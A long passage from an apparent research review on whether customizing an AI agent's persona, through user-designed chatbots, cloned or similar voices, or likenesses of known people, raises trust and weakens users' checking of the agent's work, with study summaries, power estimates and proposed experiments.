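The theory also predicts a modest effect. Customizing raised ownership by 0.78 standard deviations. If a rise of one standard deviation in ownership raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, customizing would raise trust by 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.23 standard deviations. A study would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

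The expected effect on oversight is smaller still. In Drzakowski's luggage-screening experiment, the link between trust and errors caught was weak and uncertain, at −0.15. Multiplying by that figure gives a loss of about 0.03 standard deviations, which a researcher would need more than 10,000 people per group to detect. The result is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different tasks and the 0.3 is invented. But it shows how an effect can shrink over several causal steps even when each step is real.

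Ownership could affect oversight more strongly if it worked by some route other than trust, such as making people reluctant to find fault with something they made. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, cite an experiment by Song and colleagues (2024) in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership and forgave its failures more readily. Forgiving a mistake is different from missing one, but if the woman forgives Ruby too easily for one wrong booking, she may not check the next one as closely as she should.

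### Chatbots with a face and voice the user chose

An AI agent like Ruby is closer to a chatbot than to a robot with stickers. Tong (2024) tested self-designed chatbots in *Design Me So Trust Me!*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Ten people each chose a chatbot's name, gender, appearance, voice and personality, then played a 15-minute escape-room game with it as their partner. Ten other people played the same game, each with a chatbot that one of the first ten had designed. Because both groups used the same chatbots, a charming voice or a helpful personality could not explain a difference between the groups.

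Designers scored higher on every measure of trust, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in interpersonal trust, the kind one might have in a friend, where designers averaged 22.6 out of 30 and the others 18.3 (*p* = 0.064). The difference in behaviour was much smaller. Tong counted actions such as asking the chatbot for help and following its advice. Designers averaged 6.7 and the others 6.2, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

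With ten people per group, the study had 80% power only for effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or larger, so it was too small to establish that self-design raises trust or to rule out a large effect. If the pattern is real, designing a chatbot changes how people feel about it more than it changes what they do.

One player's case shows why trust and reliance need to be measured separately. He asked the chatbot he had designed how to solve the final puzzle step by step, and it gave him a very complicated decoding procedure. He spent almost eight minutes trying to follow it, until the game ended. His behavior suggested complete trust, yet his questionnaire scores for trust were below the average for players who designed their own chatbot. He may have kept following the procedure because he had no better idea of how to solve the puzzle.

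Tong's comparison doesn't show why designers might trust their chatbots more. The more interpersonal trust a designer placed in a chatbot, the less the other user of the same chatbot tended to place in it (*r* = −0.65). With only ten pairs, this correlation may be due to chance. But it is consistent with an explanation that doesn't involve ownership, which is that people design chatbots to suit their own tastes, and those tastes may put off someone else. To separate the effect of taste from that of the work of designing, a researcher could give some people a chatbot that matches their stated preferences without letting them design it.

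Familiarity is another possible explanation. Some designers told Tong that designing the chatbot would make them trust it more because it would feel familiar. *Generative Confidants* (2026) warns that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has not weighed the benefits and risks of depending on something. The woman might feel that she knows Ruby well when she is only familiar with the voice.

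Earlier experiments on customized agents also disagree. As Tong recounts, Xiao and colleagues (2007) found that people judged an on-screen agent more trustworthy when they believed they had chosen its appearance and characteristics, even though they had no real choice. Wald and colleagues (2021) found that customizing a chatbot affected trust only indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human.

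The conclusion can depend on the comparison group. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 people chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no avatar, some picked one of seven animals from a gallery, and others described an avatar, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", for an image generator to draw.

People who created an avatar reported more rapport than people who picked one (averages of 3.96 and 3.53 on a five-point scale), but not significantly more than people who had no avatar. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference between creating and picking to the act of creation, but it could instead mean that choosing from a small gallery is a little disappointing. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust (*p* = 0.089).

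The topics people discussed may matter more for oversight. People who picked an avatar from the gallery were especially likely to discuss the AI system itself. Brandt and Wang suggest that creating an avatar turns people from evaluators of the system into co-creators. That change would be worrying in someone whose job is to evaluate an agent's proposals. But this analysis was exploratory, and talking about how an AI works is different from checking its output, since a supervisor could say nothing about the system and still open every itinerary.

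### When users change what the agent does

According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), people who build their own AI companions also choose what goes into the agent's memory, when it acts and which steps it can take without them. These choices change how the agent works, and some of them, unlike a new name, justify more trust.

Changing an agent justifies less vigilance only about what the change affects. Suppose the woman sets a limit of $500 on Ruby's purchases, and the payment system enforces it. She can reasonably stop worrying that Ruby will spend $5,000. The limit gives her no reason to believe that Ruby has the right date for the wedding, and it would not block a $420 flight on the wrong day. If setting the limit makes her feel that the whole agent is hers and under control, she may also check the date less carefully.

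Dalangin and colleagues had about 350 participants train one AI to play ordinary Tetris and another to play a harder version with vertical lines. Participants watched the AI's moves and pressed one key to encourage it or another to discourage it. They had up to 20 minutes and could watch the AI play at high speed to check its progress. Before training, they rated how trustworthy they found AI in general, and afterward they rated the AI they had trained, both on a five-point scale.

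People whose trust rose more were also more satisfied with their AI's performance. But the rise in trust was not detectably related to how well the AI played when the researchers tested it on 1,000 pieces. In ordinary Tetris, trust rose by 1.24 points among people who preferred their own AI to a pre-trained one, and by 0.53 among those who preferred the pre-trained one. In the harder version, it rose by 0.70 in the first group and fell by 0.41 in the second.

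These results give reason to doubt that people who train an AI will know how far to trust it, but they do not prove that training inflates trust. The experiment had no group that used the AI without training it, and trust in "AI" differs from trust in a particular Tetris player. The researchers had also set up the AI so that it would usually play reasonably well whatever the user did. If most of the trained AIs played about equally well, their scores could not have explained much of the variation in trust.

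Between November 2025 and April 2026, Skjuve and colleagues asked 169 users of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar systems why they had customized their AI. Most wanted more useful help. An AI they could trust and rely on was the aim of 24%, some of whom hoped to spend less time checking it. Several felt more confident in the AI's answers because they had set its tone, values, sources or boundaries.

Those settings differ in how much confidence they justify. A friendlier tone justifies none, while an instruction to use better sources might improve the answers. One participant told the AI to "double check and triple check its answers with credible sources", which could lead to real checking or just to answers that mention sources more often. Another reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent" from a customized system, but Skjuve and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that a better-behaved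 system is not necessarily more accurate. They use the term "pseudo-autonomy" for the feeling of shaping an AI whose important behaviour the provider still controls.

Other users customized their AI in ways that could help them supervise it. Nineteen percent wanted more pushback, such as honest criticism and a willingness to disagree. One participant made the AI colder and less friendly to "feel a bit more in control". An agent that points out weak arguments may help users catch their own mistakes, but it can only warn them about its own mistakes if it notices them.

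Instructions can also fail. One participant had tried to stop the AI from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Removing a permission is more reliable, since Ruby can't use the woman's bank card once she disconnects it. But if she tells Ruby to read the whole email thread before booking, she will need to check some bookings to find out whether it does.

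## Personas that resemble the user

The woman could give Ruby her own accent, or a company could match the accent to hers without telling her. Either way, she might trust the agent more because it resembles her. Most experiments on this kind of resemblance concern voices. In the most direct ones, researchers gave an AI a copy of each participant's voice and recorded whether the participant would risk money on the AI.

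### Why resemblance might raise trust

Psychologists have several explanations for similarity attraction. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, describe one called implicit egotism, in which people's good opinion of themselves extends to whatever they associate with themselves. Psychological ownership could work similarly, but implicit egotism doesn't require the user to have made or chosen the persona. People may also take a shared surface trait as a sign of deeper agreement. Someone who hears an adviser speak with her accent might assume that they like the same things, and so find the advice more useful. Or she might favour the adviser as a member of her own group.

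These explanations predict different lapses in oversight. If the woman infers shared tastes from Ruby's accent, she might accept its choice of hotel too easily but still check the date of the wedding. If she thinks well of Ruby because it reminds her of herself, she might be less careful about both.

Clifford Nass and his colleagues brought the idea into research on computers. They argued that people apply social habits to machines even though they know the machines are not human. In 2001, Nass and Lee tested this with synthetic voices that sounded extroverted or introverted, and found that people preferred the voice whose personality matched their own. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared even when personality had nothing to do with what the voice was saying. *Similarity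 is more important than expertise* (Dahlbäck and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar preference for accents like the listener's own. A supervisor with that preference could trust the worse of two agents because it had her accent.

### An AI partner with the participant's own voice

Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so an AI can resemble its user much more closely than by sharing an accent. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022) tested whether people would trust an AI that spoke in their own voice. The 1,118 participants, all from the United States or Canada, each phoned a number and read out a consent statement. For some participants, software used the recording of this statement to generate a message in their own voice.

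Each participant then played one round of a game online. They could choose "out" and keep a small sum, or choose "in" and depend on a partner. The partner could keep the money, which left the participant with nothing, or roll a die. If the partner rolled, the participant won a larger sum unless the die showed a one.

Eyal Zamir, who reviewed a later version of the study for the law site Jotwell in 2024, gives the sums as $1.25 for choosing "out" and $3.50 for winning. With a partner who was certain to roll, a participant who chose "in" could therefore expect:

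5/6 × $3.50 ≈ $2.92

To make the most money on average, she should choose "in" whenever she thinks the chance that the partner will roll is above 1.25/2.92, or about 43%.

The partner was always an AI. About half of the participants received a message from it before they decided, usually a promise to roll. The researchers took the wording from messages that people had sent each other in earlier studies of the game. They varied the form of the message and whether participants knew that the partner was an AI, which gave seven groups:

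| Message | Participants not told about the AI | Participants told about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 236 |
| Text | 109 | no such group |
| Default male voice | 108 | 107 |
| Clone of the participant's voice | 112 | 115 |

Overall, 75.4% of participants chose "in". The highest rate, 89.5%, was among people who heard a clone of their own voice and knew their partner was an AI.

Telling participants about the AI did not reduce their trust. About 75% chose "in" whether or not the researchers had told them. With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about five percentage points either way, so a large overall effect is unlikely. Among participants who heard a clone, the observed rate was higher with disclosure.

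Disclosure had a large effect in another study, a field experiment in China by Luo and colleagues that Schanke and colleagues cite. Telling customers that a sales caller was a chatbot reduced loan renewals by 79.7%. Schanke and colleagues suggest that the voices in their own study, which were made from phone recordings, were rough enough for participants to guess that their partner was a machine. If so, the disclosure told many participants something they already suspected.

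In a second experiment, 666 people who all knew their partner was an AI heard a clone of their own voice, the default male voice or a randomly chosen voice. The researchers compared the message with the participant's recording on four acoustic features: pitch, the balance of tone and noise, and two kinds of unsteadiness. The closer the match, the more likely the participant was to choose "in". The researchers concluded that clones raise trust by sounding similar to the participant. But they randomly assigned only the voices, not how closely each one matched the participant's, so some other quality that the clones shared could explain the result.

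The same researchers later published *Digital Lyrebirds* in *Management Science*. Half of the participants heard a random voice and half heard a clone of their own. The clone again raised trust, and the researchers found no evidence that disclosing the use of AI weakened this effect. They also found that the effect was stronger when the audio was clearer and of higher quality, and that it arose at least partly because the clone made the partner seem similar to the participant.

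### Trust that was never misplaced

The 2022 results are weaker than the 89.5% figure suggests. The seven groups allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Before Schanke and colleagues corrected for this, the disclosed clone beat silence at the 1% significance level and the default voice at the 5% level. After the correction, the levels were 5% and 10%. The comparison with the default voice, which matters more because both groups heard a spoken message, no longer met the usual 5% threshold.

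The intercept of a regression in the paper implies that only about 53% of people who heard a clone chose "in". That is hard to reconcile with the rates in the rest of the paper, so those rates and the later version are better evidence.

The clone also did no better than the undisclosed text message. Perhaps a cloned voice adds little trust to a typed promise, while the default voice reduces it. The default voice was male for everyone, so for women the clone differed from it in gender as well as in likeness to the user. The random voices in the later version are a better comparison and make it more likely that the likeness itself has an effect. But a user who already reads Ruby's requests as text might not trust them more if Ruby read them aloud in the user's own voice.

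The main limitation for oversight is that the AI always rolled the die, so trusting it was the right choice even if the die then showed a one. At the later version's stakes, each extra person whom the clone persuaded to choose "in" would gain $1.67 on average. If the AI had rolled only 30% of the time, choosing "in" would have been worth about $0.88, and each extra person would have lost about $0.37 on average. The experiment can't show whether a clone would be as persuasive in that case, because participants played once and had no record of the AI's conduct.

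As in other economic games, participants had nothing to check, so trusting the clone did not mean checking less.

In 2024, Greif registered *Do You Trust Your Own Voice?*, a trust game with a planned 2,800 listeners. The human partners could keep the money, so trusting them could be a mistake. Despite the title, the artificial voices differ in gender and age, not in how much they resemble the listener. The registry lists no results.

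Zamir points out that participants in the cloning experiment were told their partner was a machine, but not that it was imitating them. Some may never have noticed. *VoiceMorph* (2025) explains that people hear their own speech partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds different to them. A user who cloned her own voice for Ruby would know whose voice it was, and the experiments don't show how that knowledge would affect her.

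### Voices that are similar but not cloned

A company can make an agent sound like a user without copying her voice exactly. Jaggy and colleagues recorded people's voices and had each person rate 100 strangers of the same gender from clips of up to five seconds. Software measured how similar each stranger's voice was to the listener's. Among the 93 people in the analysis, the typical correlation between measured similarity and ratings was 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.15 for likability. The relationship was steeper among the most similar voices.

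A correlation of 0.16 is small. Squared, it corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in how a typical listener ranked the voices. The paper's figure of 19% also counts differences between listeners, such as some rating every voice higher. The clips were recordings of real people reading aloud, and the listeners didn't have to act on what they heard.

Hyun's doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), compared voices by timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. In five laboratory studies, people trusted a recommender more when its timbre was closer to their own, and were more likely to accept its recommendation. This held for both human and AI recommenders.

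Hyun's later paper, in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, studies real investment decisions. She analyzed more than 7,000 pitches on the television show *Shark Tank* and found that entrepreneurs who sounded more like the investors were more persuasive, according to University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026). This is more informative than a rating because the investors had their own money at stake. But Hyun did not assign the voices, and people who sound alike may also share a background that helps one understand the other's business.

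Hyun also analysed 2,791 campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new projects. She could not record the funders, so she measured how close each speaker's voice was to average, and found that campaigns whose speakers' voices were closer to average raised more money. This result is harder to attribute to similarity, because Jaggy and colleagues found that average voices were no more likable than others and hardly more trustworthy.

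The effect on Kickstarter was weaker when the website's staff had endorsed a project. Hyun told Nautilus, in *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), that similarity matters most when people have no other way to evaluate what they hear. If that is true of agents, showing the woman her cousin's email beside the flight request might reduce the influence of Ruby's voice. However, a supervisor who trusts the voice might never open the email, whereas funders see an endorsement without having to look for it.

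A persona can also resemble the user too closely. The Advertising Research Foundation describes a study in which advertisements worked best when the faces in them were about 57% similar to the viewer's, and less well when the likeness was closer. Hyun used voices that were similar to the participants' but not exact copies, and she suspects that closer matches might seem creepy. In the cloning experiments, however, clearer clones raised trust more. People may respond differently to faces and voices, or they may have trusted the clones partly because they did not recognise them.

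### Matching personality, gender and age

An agent could also match a user's personality, gender or age. The evidence is less consistent than for timbre, partly because some studies use "similar" to mean that the agent matches the user on a measured trait, and others to mean that the user feels the agent is like them.

For *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (2024), a doctoral thesis at North Carolina State University, Goodman had 150 people consult four voice assistants about medical symptoms. About half the participants were aged 18 to 30, and the rest were 65 or older. The voices were male or female and younger or older, and all gave equivalent guidance on how urgently to seek care. Participants said how likely they were to follow the advice, then rated their trust in each assistant.

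Matching a participant's gender and age did not significantly predict trust, but feeling similar to the assistant did for all four voices. Voice design had only a small effect on trust and on participants' intention to rely on the advice.

The link between felt similarity and trust doesn't show that similarity caused the trust. People who liked an assistant may have concluded that it was like them. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues found some evidence of such projection when 388 people judged the personalities of artificial voices. Participants tended to attribute their own personality to the first voice they heard, an effect that came mainly from men, particularly those listening to male voices.

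*Sound Familiar?* (2025), from the University of Michigan, reports a different result for gender in self-driving cars. More than 300 American drivers watched six short videos in which a car's voice explained what it was doing. They trusted the car more, both as a machine and emotionally, when its voice matched their gender. Supervising a car means watching for danger and taking over, but these drivers only watched videos and gave ratings, so the study did not test whether a matching voice made them less vigilant.

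*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot sales calls, in which no kind of voice had a general advantage. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference to persuasion, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, so an average over all customers could hide cases where a voice that matched the customer was more persuasive.

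Nass and Lee's finding about personality has not held up well with more natural voices. They built their voices from calculated settings, which may have exaggerated the difference between introverts and extroverts. In *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) generated four voices from recordings of real people with very high or low extraversion scores. Each of 146 computing students heard two of the voices read a five-minute passage about job burnout.

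The researchers report no significant correlation between students' extraversion and how much they liked the first voice, but this is a poor test of similarity attraction. If people like voices that match their own personality, extraverts should like the extraverted voices more and the introverted voices less, and these effects would cancel out when combined.

The separate results are more informative, and they don't show similarity attraction either. Among students who first heard an extraverted voice, extraversion and liking were unrelated (correlation −0.02). Among those who first heard an introverted voice, the more extraverted students were, the more they liked it (0.28, *p* = 0.019), which is the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts. That analysis was exploratory, and only one speaker represented each combination of gender and personality. The study measured liking and similar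 impressions but not trust.

### When a similar voice gives false information

In most of these studies, the voice said nothing false, but Snyder, Mendu and colleagues (2023), in *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, had voice assistants give 401 people misinformation about COVID-19. Some participants chose one of five voices, some believed that the researchers had matched the assistant to their personality, and others were given a voice. The researchers assigned voices at random to everyone who didn't choose, so only some of these people got a voice that matched their personality.

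Participants who felt that the assistant's personality resembled theirs rated it as more trustworthy, whether or not it really was similar, according to the Penn State release in Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined*. Snyder and colleagues expected these participants to believe more of the misinformation, but found that those who were not vaccinated believed less of it.

NJIT, the lead author's university, reports that 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get vaccinated after hearing the false claims. Of those 41, 25 had heard an assistant with a personality like their own, and they were half of the unvaccinated participants with a matching assistant. If these figures describe the same group, about 50 people had a match and 58 did not, and 16 of those 58 (28%) changed their minds. The widely reported figure of 38% is the share of all 108 who changed their minds,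 whether or not their assistant matched.

According to the paper's abstract, people moved towards vaccination, and so away from the misinformation, though some press accounts leave the direction unclear. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, suggests that people process a message more carefully when it comes from a voice like their own. If that were generally true, a matching persona could help a supervisor notice errors.

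However, the study did not observe careful processing, so people may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as annoyance at an assistant that seemed pushy. Intending to get vaccinated is also different from recognising a particular claim as false. The analysis involved few people, and Sundar says others should replicate it before anyone applies it.

### Separating liking from checking

To find out whether people check an agent's work less when its voice resembles their own, researchers would need to give participants work to check. Suppose they clone every participant's voice and use the clones for agents that propose travel bookings. A few bookings are wrong, and participants can discover this by opening an email. Half of the participants hear their own voice, and the rest hear the clone of someone of the same gender with a similar accent. If each clone is played both to the person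 it copies and to another participant, differences in sound quality can't explain the result.

The researchers would record how much participants like the voice, how often they open the emails, and which bookings they approve. Several outcomes are possible:

| Own voice compared with a stranger's | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Liked more, same checking, same errors caught | The voice is pleasant but doesn't weaken oversight |
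| Emails opened less often, fewer errors caught | People check less |
| Same checking, fewer errors caught, more good bookings approved | People are readier to approve |
| Same checking, fewer errors caught, no more good bookings approved | People are worse at recognising errors |
| More errors caught | People examine a similar voice more closely |

Such an experiment would have to be large. If people catch 60% of errors when the agent has a stranger's voice and 50% when it has their own, and each person sees one wrong booking, researchers would need about 385 people per group for 80% power to detect the difference. Showing each person more errors would reduce that number, but participants who kept finding mistakes would soon stop trusting the agent, whatever it sounded like.

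An experiment could also vary the kind of error, with some bookings having the wrong date and others the right date but a hotel the participant would dislike. If people infer shared tastes from a similar voice, they should miss more of the bad hotels but no more of the wrong dates. If they miss more of both, a general good opinion of the agent is a better explanation.

Researchers could also tell half of each group whose voice they were hearing. Recognizing the voice might make people warier of the agent or fonder of it. Without that comparison, results from people who never noticed the likeness would poorly predict how someone who had cloned her own voice for an agent would supervise it.

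## Personas modelled on people the user knows

The woman could give Ruby her brother's voice instead of her own, and some of her trust in him might carry over to the agent. Something similar happens between people. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instantly liking a stranger who resembles a dear friend. It also cites evidence that a familiar voice can call up a listener's associations with a person even when she can't identify the voice.

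Distrust could carry over too. If the brother is charming but often misses trains, his voice might make the woman check an itinerary more carefully. However, people will mostly choose personas modelled on someone they think well of, so a carried-over attitude is more likely to raise trust than to lower it.

### Acquaintances, celebrities and impersonation

A persona can copy an acquaintance or a celebrity. A woman who gives an AI agent her brother's voice may have decades of evidence about how carefully he reads an email, but the voice is no evidence about the agent, because she added it herself. She knows a television presenter only through a public image, but if a travel company has licensed the presenter's voice for its agent, she may infer that the presenter vouches for the product. That would be some evidence about the agent, though perhaps not much.

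In an impersonation, the listener believes the real person is speaking. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025), in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, staged scam calls among 14 relatives and friends and found that a cloned familiar voice from a trusted number was highly persuasive.

A victim of such a call is wrong about who is asking for money. Sending it to a brother in trouble would be sensible if the caller were really him. Participants in the scam study suggested that families agree on a secret codeword to expose impostors. A codeword would not help the woman with the wedding flight, who already knows she is talking to Ruby and needs to find out whether the ceremony is on Friday or Saturday.

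A voice that the user knows is an AI persona can mislead other people who hear it. If Ruby phones the woman's mother to ask about the dress code, the mother may think her son is calling. According to Kuch and colleagues, listeners can be good at recognising whose voice a clone copies but only modestly better than chance at telling that it is synthetic.

A company could also borrow a familiar voice without telling the user. Nawshin, in *Are Familiar Voices more Trustworthy?*, points out that a voice assistant in someone's home may record friends and relatives as well as its owner. The company could blend a little of those friends' and relatives' voices into the assistant's. The owner would still know she was talking to a machine, so this would not be impersonation in the sense used here. But if she didn't notice the resemblance, she couldn't allow for its influence on her.

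### An agent modelled on a professor

The most direct evidence that a familiar persona raises trust comes from Purdue University, where Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026) had participants talk with AI-driven agents in virtual reality for *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, one agent looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor the participants knew, while the other had a generic appearance. The researchers gave both agents the same level of knowledge about game development.

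Participants rated the agent modelled on Howard as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likable. According to the university's announcement, people are "significantly more likely" to trust such an agent, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of participants. A statistically significant difference can be small, so the announcement alone doesn't show how much a familiar persona affects trust.

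Two remarks in the announcement by Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, fit poorly with the experiment it describes. She says people used features such as thick-framed glasses or a beret "to recognize themselves", and that immersion rose once participants heard "what they perceived as their own voice". Those remarks would suit an agent that copied the participant, but the paper's title and the description of the agents both point to a familiar professor, so the result probably concerns a known person. Guo may have meant that people recognised the professor, or she may have been describing other work. Either way, her remarks are poor evidence about which of Howard's features mattered.

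The announcement also claims that the familiar agent got better ratings "regardless of its actual competence". But the two agents had the same knowledge, so comparing them can only show that familiarity raises the ratings of a competent agent. To learn whether familiarity hides incompetence, researchers would have to let the familiar agent make mistakes and see whether participants noticed.

The ratings may reflect more than trust, since students who meet a likeness of their own professor may feel awkward about calling it untrustworthy. Cronje also observes in *Trust Towards Virtual Humans* that researchers have no established measure of interpersonal trust designed for virtual humans in virtual reality.

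Howard's voice and face might also appeal to people who have never met him. Researchers can test this by asking strangers to judge the same agents. If strangers also preferred the agent modelled on Howard, familiarity could not fully explain the preference. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) included a comparison of this kind in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*. They cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then collected ratings from 47 of these people and 47 others who did not know the voices.

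### Recognition or borrowed expertise

Even if strangers had no preference, participants may have trusted the agent because they credited it with Howard's expertise, rather than because he was familiar. Howard teaches game development, which the agents talked about.

That would be a reasonable guess, since someone who builds a virtual copy of a professor might well give it his lecture notes. It was wrong here because the generic agent knew just as much, but participants had no obvious way to tell. The same guess would be unreasonable for the woman, because she knows that she changed only Ruby's voice.

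The two explanations predict different failures of oversight. Suppose the brother is a tax accountant. If the woman credits Ruby with his expertise, she may accept its advice about tax deductions too readily but check its flights as before. If recognition alone makes her trust Ruby, she may accept both too readily. Telling her that Ruby doesn't have her brother's knowledge might stop her from crediting it with his expertise, but it would have little effect on a warm feeling about his voice.

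To separate the explanations, researchers could vary whom the agent resembles. All the agents would discuss game development with the same knowledge. The table shows how each explanation predicts that trust would compare with trust in a generic agent:

| Agent modelled on | Recognition alone | Borrowed expertise | Attitude to the person carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor of game development whom participants know and like | Higher | Higher | Higher |
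| A cashier at the campus café whom they know and like | Higher | Same | Higher |
| A professor of game development whom they have never met | Same | Higher | Same |
| Someone they know and distrust, with no expertise in games | Higher | Same | Lower |

The Purdue experiment resembles the top row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The case of the distrusted person is especially informative because it is the only one where recognition and a carried-over attitude predict opposite results.

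Invented ratings show how the comparison would work. Suppose participants rate their trust in the generic agent at 4.0 out of 7, the known cashier at 4.2, the unknown professor at 4.8 and the known professor at 5.1. A study with only the generic agent and the known professor would find that a familiar persona raises trust by 1.1 points. Testing all four shows that familiarity alone adds 0.2 points and expertise alone adds 0.8. The remaining 0.1 comes from combining the two, perhaps because participants believe in the expertise of a professor they have heard lecture.

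The choice of a cashier matters because people may assume that an expert in one subject is also an expert in another. Yang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents*, using an agent without a familiar face. Twenty-four students worked with it on a jigsaw puzzle of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* while talking about the painting. In some rounds the agent always placed pieces correctly, and in others it had only a 25% chance of doing so. The researchers separately gave it either expert or superficial knowledge of the painting.

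Students thought the agent more knowledgeable when it was good at the puzzle (4.73 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.039), although its knowledge of art was no greater. Their average trust also depended on both abilities:

| | Superficial knowledge of art | Expert knowledge of art |
|---|---|---|
| Poor at the puzzle | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| Good at the puzzle | 5.08 | 5.39 |

An agent that was poor at the puzzle gained about a point of trust by talking well about Munch, although this did not improve its puzzle skills. The questionnaire measured trust in the agent as a whole, so its better conversation justified some of the gain. Still, a supervisor who judges an agent as a whole may trust it with one task because it is good at another. If an agent modelled on a chemistry professor gained trust when it discussed games, that trust could also have come from its perceived expertise in chemistry.

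To test oversight, the comparison would need planted errors, some about game development and some about an unrelated subject. If the effect comes from borrowed expertise, participants should miss more errors mainly in the professor's own subject, unless his authority carries over to other subjects, as the jigsaw experiment suggests it can. If it comes from recognition, they should miss more errors in both subjects, including when the agent is modelled on the cashier.

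### A familiar voice on an unfamiliar character

Kuch and colleagues tested how far people's impressions of someone they know carry over to a clone of that person's voice. They distinguish three possible results, illustrated here with Ruby. In *identity activation*, the woman recognises her brother's voice and thinks of him. In *trait transfer*, she also judges Ruby to have some of his traits, such as his patience. In *person reconstruction*, she judges Ruby much as she judges him in all respects. Only the last two would change what she expects of the agent's work.

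In two studies, participants first rated someone they knew. They then watched a virtual character speak twice, once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. The character's appearance and words stayed the same. If the person's traits carry over with the voice, participants should rate the character more like that person when it speaks in the familiar voice.

The researchers therefore analysed the distance between each participant's rating of the familiar person and their rating of the character. If a student rates her lecturer 6 for likability, the character with the stranger's voice 3 and the character with the lecturer's voice 4, the distance falls from 3 to 2. This method also works for people whom participants dislike, since the familiar voice should then lower the character's rating.

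In the first study, held at a university, 17 students heard a clone of their own lecturer's voice for about 14 seconds. The second study was online and used the voices of two social media creators. Its 65 participants had to know one creator's real name and stage name and to have watched or heard that creator's work in the past three months. They listened for about 43 seconds.

| Outcome | Lecturer, 17 people | Online creators, 65 people |
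|---|---|---|
| Likability | Closer to the real person (*p* = 0.010) | No significant difference |
| Agreeableness | Closer (*p* = 0.038) | No significant difference |
| Extraversion | No significant difference | Closer (*p* = 0.041) |
| Competence | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust | Not measured | No significant difference |

The effects on likability and agreeableness did not appear again in the larger study, and extraversion took their place. The larger study tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If a familiar voice had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

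1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The extraversion result could easily be luck. Extraversion is also the trait that a voice reveals most directly, as Kuch and colleagues point out, because outgoing people tend to speak with more force and variation.

The lack of an effect on trust is more informative, but it has limits. The online study had 80% power to detect a change of roughly 0.3 standard deviations in the distance between trust in the creator and trust in the character, so it could have missed a smaller one. Trust in the character can also change while this distance stays the same. If a fan rates the creator 5, the character with a stranger's voice 4 and the character with the creator's voice 6, trust in the character has risen by two points, but the distance is 1 in both cases. This would require the fan to trust the character with the creator's voice more than the creator, which was probably rare.

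Like the Purdue study, the study with the lecturer used someone who taught the participants, but the lecturer's clone recited test sentences chosen for their sounds rather than talking about the lecturer's subject. Ratings of its competence did not move detectably closer to the lecturer's. This fits the idea that the Purdue agent seemed knowledgeable because it talked about Howard's subject. With 17 people, however, the lecturer study could reliably detect only large effects.

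The online participants' comments suggest that a familiar voice can prompt scrutiny. They mentioned recognising the cloned voice 17 times and often described how it differed from the original. They called the stranger's voice natural or pleasant five times and the familiar one only once. People who know a voice well may notice small faults in a copy of it without noticing a wrong date in what it says. But at least some of these listeners were attending to the content, since those who expressed distrust mostly objected to statements they thought were false, not to the use of a voice they knew.

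Better technology could change the result. Kuch and colleagues used cloning systems from papers published in 2023 and 2024. Participants often found the character's face stiff, and some thought the voice didn't match it. The Purdue agent looked and sounded like Howard, and participants could hold a conversation with it. An agent that only speaks has no face to clash with its voice, so the brother's voice in the woman's headphones might influence her more than these studies found. A close relative may also have more influence than a lecturer or an online creator.

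### Trust ratings and choices for a look-alike

In *Enhancing Trust in Telepresence* (2024), 38 people watched videos of two avatars, or digital figures. One was modelled on a volunteer's appearance and the other on an AI-generated face. Each avatar appeared three times: looking straight at the viewer, looking away part of the time, or making no eye contact.

Participants decided whether to trust each figure in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Afterwards they rated how trustworthy the figures seemed. The ratings and the choices gave different answers:

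| | Modelled on a real person | AI-generated face |
|---|---|---|
| Average trustworthiness, out of 7 | 4.07 | 3.65 |
| Choices to trust, out of 114 | 51 | 51 |

Participants rated the look-alike as significantly more trustworthy, but they chose to trust the two figures equally often. Eye contact affected their choices more than resemblance did. Participants trusted the figures 43 times out of 76 when the figures looked away part of the time, and 23 out of 76 when the figures made no eye contact.

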